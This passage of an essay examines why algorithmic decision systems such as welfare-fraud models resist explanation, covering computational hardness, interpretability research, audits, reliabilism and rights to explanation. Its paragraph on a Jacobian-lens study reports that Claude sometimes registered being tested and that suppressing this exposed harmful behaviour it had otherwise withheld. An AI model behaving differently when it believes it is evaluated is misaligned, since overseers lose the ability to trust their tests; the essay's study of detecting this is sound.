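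Testing every combination of inputs quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 60 yes-or-no inputs, a computer that tested a billion combinations a second would need more than 36 years to test them all. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, many of them with more than two possible values.

An auditor may have no quick way to answer some questions about a decision system. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who meet a long list of conditions, such as "has a job or savings" and "has no job or has a guarantor". The same facts appear in many of the conditions, so meeting one may mean failing another. Deciding whether any applicant could meet them all is the satisfiability problem. Nobody has found a method that solves it quickly for every list, and most computer scientists think none exists.

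Neural networks inherit this difficulty because they can represent such lists. If x and y are each 0 or 1, and ReLU again turns negative numbers into 0, then:

- "not x" is 1 − x
- "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1)
- "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

A developer could combine these to build a network that outputs 1 only for someone who meets every condition. Suppose the network refuses an applicant and she asks whether any change would get her approved. This is the same as asking whether the network would approve anyone, so a counterfactual explanation can be as hard to find as a solution to the satisfiability problem. An ensemble of decision trees can pose the same problem. If each tree checks one condition and adds a point when the applicant meets it, the total equals the number of trees only for someone who meets every condition.

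Like the impossibility results for attribution methods, this is about the worst case. Software solves many large satisfiability problems quickly, and a trained model may be much easier to analyse than one designed to be difficult. The difficulty also depends on the type of model. With a simple points system, an auditor can find the fewest changes needed for approval by adding changes in order of points gained, largest first, until the total reaches the threshold. With a single decision tree, she can check each branch that ends in approval. An organisation that expects to answer such questions can therefore choose a model that makes them easy to answer.

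### More functions than short descriptions

Even the 20-input tool might be impossible to summarise. There are 1,048,576 possible applicants, each of whom a tool could approve or refuse, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tools. But there are fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of 1,000 bits (about 125 typed characters) or less. Each description can exactly match only one tool, so fewer than one tool in 2^1,047,575 has an exact description that short. Nearly all the others have no exact description much shorter than a list of every applicant and the result.

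This remains true even if the tool must be sensible in one respect. Suppose each input is a point in the applicant's favour, and gaining one may never turn an approval into a refusal. At least 2^184,756 possible tools meet this requirement, so most of them cannot be described in 1,000 bits.

The argument is correct, but developers do not pick tools at random from this set. A points system that gives each input a whole number from −100 to 100 and compares the total with a threshold needs about 170 bits. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each needs about 320,000 bits plus a short description of how its neurons connect, and the total is less than a third of the length of the full list. The counting argument therefore does not show whether a particular trained model has a short description.

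The length of a description doesn't determine whether people can understand it. Network A, the small network that wrongly flagged a half-year worker, fits on one line, but one of its internal values corresponds to nothing a caseworker would want to know. However, a caseworker may not need an exact description. A summary that is right for 99% of real applicants could be short and useful, provided she knows where it fails. The counting argument establishes that nobody can promise a short, exact summary of every accurate system before seeing it.

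### How far reverse-engineering has come

None of these arguments shows that existing neural networks are beyond understanding, so how much researchers can learn about them is partly a practical question. In much recent work, researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that may correspond to recognisable concepts. In circuit tracing, they estimate how features influence one another and draw the result as a diagram. But each diagram describes the model's computation for only one input, so it mostly provides what Creel calls run transparency.

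Other researchers train sparse models, in which most connections between neurons have a weight of zero. If 1,000 neurons each take input from 1,000 others, there are a million connections to examine, but only 10,000 if each takes input from ten. Training a new model this way can make it easier to trace but possibly less capable, and it does not explain models already in use.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for concepts a model could put into words but had not yet written. A language model represents its state at each stage of processing as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how small changes in this vector would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This method, called the Jacobian lens,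 gives a ranked list of words for any point in the processing. The J-space is the part of the model's state that a few such words can describe.

They then changed the J-space to test whether it affected the output. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Replacing the "Soccer" pattern with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and saw the effect change.

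The J-space typically contained 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept, and never more than 10% of the variance in its overall internal activity. These percentages don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the J-space explains. Suppose a model has two internal values, one that is either −10 or 10 and another that is either −1 or 1, with both signs equally common. The second value accounts for only about 1% of the total variance, but the model could base its decision entirely on it.

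In the experiments, the researchers split each concept's representation in two. Swapping only the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. So the J-space affects a model's reports of what it is thinking of far more than its size suggests.

The J-space matters more for some tasks than for others. When the researchers suppressed it, the model did much worse at translation, summarising and questions that required several steps of reasoning, but almost as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text and answering multiple-choice questions. Anthropic acknowledges that most of what a language model does, such as writing fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. Sorting benefit applications may resemble these simpler tasks, in which case the lens could reveal little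 about how the model sorts them.

A model can use a concept that does not appear in the lens. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place. An auditor who did not find "nationality" in the lens therefore could not conclude that nationality had no effect on a recommendation. The method also covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results for the first third of the processing are mostly unreadable.

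The lens may be more useful for finding out whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, which behaviour alone may not reveal. During evaluations of Claude, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Suppressing these concepts could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. But the lens requires access to a model's internal values, so an agency that only sends text to a supplier's computers could not use it.

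No single percentage can express how much of a model researchers understand. One reasonable measure would be how often an explanation correctly predicts the output for new cases, but even this needs a baseline for comparison. If a lender approves 95% of applicants, the explanation "it approves everyone" correctly predicts 95% of its decisions but explains none of the refusals.

In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) argues that explanations may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, but that this is less of a problem than it seems. Whether he is right depends on what people can learn about a model without examining its internal workings.

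### What is always open to examination

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build each system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use, and others can examine both the purpose and the decision. An investigator can ask what alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and can compare the system's inputs and outputs with what happened to the people affected. Kroll therefore thinks that talk of unavoidable black boxes excuses the people in charge. He would call it malpractice for them to deploy a system without establishing that it is adequate.

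With this kind of examination, a reviewer can reject a model without explaining its calculations. Kroll imagines a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Clothing quality might correlate strongly with income, but wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily dress better to get a loan. A reviewer who asked whether the model suited its purpose should reject it.

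The Dutch welfare models support much of Kroll's argument. Discovering that Rotterdam had never run its own check for bias did not require following the 500 trees in the city's model. In Amsterdam, comparing errors across groups revealed more about the model than its readable curves did.

Kroll's conclusion that no system is wholly inscrutable does not imply that anyone can understand a system completely. He accepts that mathematics limits the analysis of software and that an audit is not guaranteed to uncover how a system works. He responds that engineers can design systems to avoid these limits, but this does little to help someone auditing an existing system.

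Testing a system from the outside can also miss rare faults. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no serious errors. She can be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors in such cases is below 0.1%. In a million similar decisions, the system could still make nearly 1,000 serious errors, and the test would not show whom they affect.

Kroll's approach also depends on records and access. He acknowledges that the people who need information about a system's design often cannot get it, and that some developers apply machine learning to data without considering what the result should capture. In that case, an investigator may find that nobody ever had a good reason to think the system was adequate, which is useful to know but does not show how the system will treat the next applicant.

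### Relying on a system because it works

People have often relied on methods they could not follow in detail. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) points out that physicists used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, even though some of these simulations were inscrutable in practice.

Computational reliabilism turns this practice into a theory of justification. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 that someone is justified in believing a result if a reliable computer simulation produced it. She does not need to know how. Hatherley describes three kinds of evidence that supporters of the theory use to judge whether an AI system is reliable:

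- its technical quality, including its design, maintenance and accuracy
- its use of established scientific knowledge
- how well it fits the aims of the scientific and public communities that are to accept its results.

On this theory, a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system should defer to it if it is more reliable than she is. Hatherley objects that it is often unclear which is more reliable. Researchers have claimed that AI outperforms experts at certain tasks, but these claims have typically proved exaggerated or misleading under closer scrutiny. Which is more reliable can also depend on the patients used in the comparison.

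Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are young and 100 are elderly. The system is right about 846 young patients and 74 elderly ones, or 92% overall. Doctors are right about 810 young patients and 90 elderly ones, or 90% overall. The system is more reliable for patients in general, but doctors are much more reliable for the elderly. Grouping patients by sex or hospital might give another answer for the same person. Hatherley sees no obvious reason why one of these comparisons should always take priority.

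His objection is convincing for close comparisons, but it does not refute the theory. He accepts that reliabilism works when one side is demonstrably more reliable. More evidence can also settle some comparisons, although narrower groups provide fewer cases to learn from.

A less accurate opinion can still be useful. Suppose a system diagnoses 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly and a doctor 80%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the system would be right and the doctor wrong 180 times, and the reverse would happen 80 times. When they disagree, the system would be right only 69% of the time, so the doctor has good reason to look again before deferring to the system.

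Reliability also has to be measured against something. Creel notes that scientists often have no way to check a result except by computing it, which is one reason she thinks they should keep looking for transparency. Cosmologists accepted both CLASS and CAMB as standard packages, but that did not guarantee that they were free of errors. A benefits agency that never re-examines its refusals faces a similar problem. Under reliabilism, years of use do not justify relying on a system unless someone has checked its results.

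### Whether people are held to a lower standard

Critics of transparency requirements argue that they hold machines to a higher standard than people. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, reports the argument of Zerilli and colleagues (2019) that human decision-makers and bureaucracies can be as complex and mysterious as algorithms. We rely on judges and committee members without knowing how their brains work. Alex London (2019) made a similar point about medicine, noting that many common treatments work in ways that patients, doctors and researchers do not fully understand.

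A committee that rejects a job applicant might explain that her references were unconvincing, and nobody expects it to describe its members' neurons. If such an explanation is enough, demanding an account of every weight in a neural network would be a double standard.

This argument is strong against requiring complete understanding but weak against requiring reasons. The committee still has to say something about the references, and a system that gives no reasons doesn't meet that ordinary standard. The standard is also hard to apply to a machine. Vaassen points out that a committee's reasons refer to its beliefs and goals, and many philosophers doubt that current AI systems have any.

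People and models can also be examined in different ways. An appeal panel can ask a caseworker to explain her decision, though the reason she gives may not be the real one. An auditor can rerun a model on the same files with one fact changed, but this test would be less reliable with a caseworker because she would remember the files.

An automated system should be compared with whatever would replace it. When Amsterdam ended its pilot, for example, it went back to caseworkers, who were also biased. That does not mean the city should have kept the model, but rejecting a model because nobody fully understands it makes little sense if nobody has examined the people who would take over.

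### Decisions that are owed an explanation

Accuracy and fairness may not be enough when a decision shapes someone's life. Vaassen argues that people plan for such decisions, for instance by choosing a degree or gaining experience. If they cannot find out which factors count, they cannot prepare effectively, which undermines their autonomy, or ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. The problem would remain even if the system were perfectly reliable and unbiased, and even if another decision-maker double-checked every result.

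Vaassen considers a system transparent to someone to the extent that she can grasp what causes its outcomes. She needs to know which factors matter and how changing them would change the result. She does not need to know the mechanism, just as someone can use a volume control without understanding the electronics behind it. This account places the same duty on human decision-makers, so it avoids the double standard that worries Zerilli and colleagues.

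This standard is much lower than complete understanding, but it can require information earlier than a right to an explanation usually does. Someone may need to know what the decision depends on before she applies, not only after a refusal. The Canadian visa applicants who asked one another how large a bank balance to show wanted this kind of information.

The argument is weaker when less is at stake, so it gives little support to explaining why a website showed someone a particular advertisement. It is also weaker when a decision depends on something a person cannot change, such as her age, because an explanation may help her predict the result but not influence it. A claimant's autonomy hardly entitles her to learn how to avoid a fraud investigation, although it might entitle her to know which honest mistakes could trigger one.

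An explanation also has to be faithful to serve this purpose. If a lender tells an applicant to save more when the model refused her because of her postcode, she may spend years on the wrong goal. She would have been better off knowing that the lender could not explain its decision.

Kroll, by contrast, does not think an individual right to an explanation solves the problem of opacity. He argues that such a right fails to address effects on whole groups and may not even help the person understand her own case. The first point is correct but does not defeat Vaassen's argument, which is about individuals. Thousands of accurate individual explanations might never reveal that a system wrongly refuses migrants more often than others, but an audit that revealed this would not tell a migrant what to change in her application.

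In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón (2025) propose a way to govern systems that nobody fully understands. An organisation should first remove avoidable opacity, such as unclear refusal letters and missing documentation. It should then limit the effects of whatever opacity remains, and rely on independent oversight to justify trust. In their example, a hospital uses an uninterpretable network to look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The hospital restricts what the network may do on its own, records each diagnosis and lets patients consult a human expert.

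Herrera and Calderón compare trusting automated systems without fully understanding them to trusting vaccines without understanding the biochemistry. The comparison is reasonable only if the oversight is equally good. Regulators approve vaccines after trials that measure their effects on recipients, and can withdraw a vaccine if problems appear later. Herrera and Calderón offer a theoretical framework and do not test whether their proposed institutions would catch errors. A benefits agency that wanted the same kind of trust would need to measure its wrongful refusals, let outsiders check the results, and be prepared to stop using the system.
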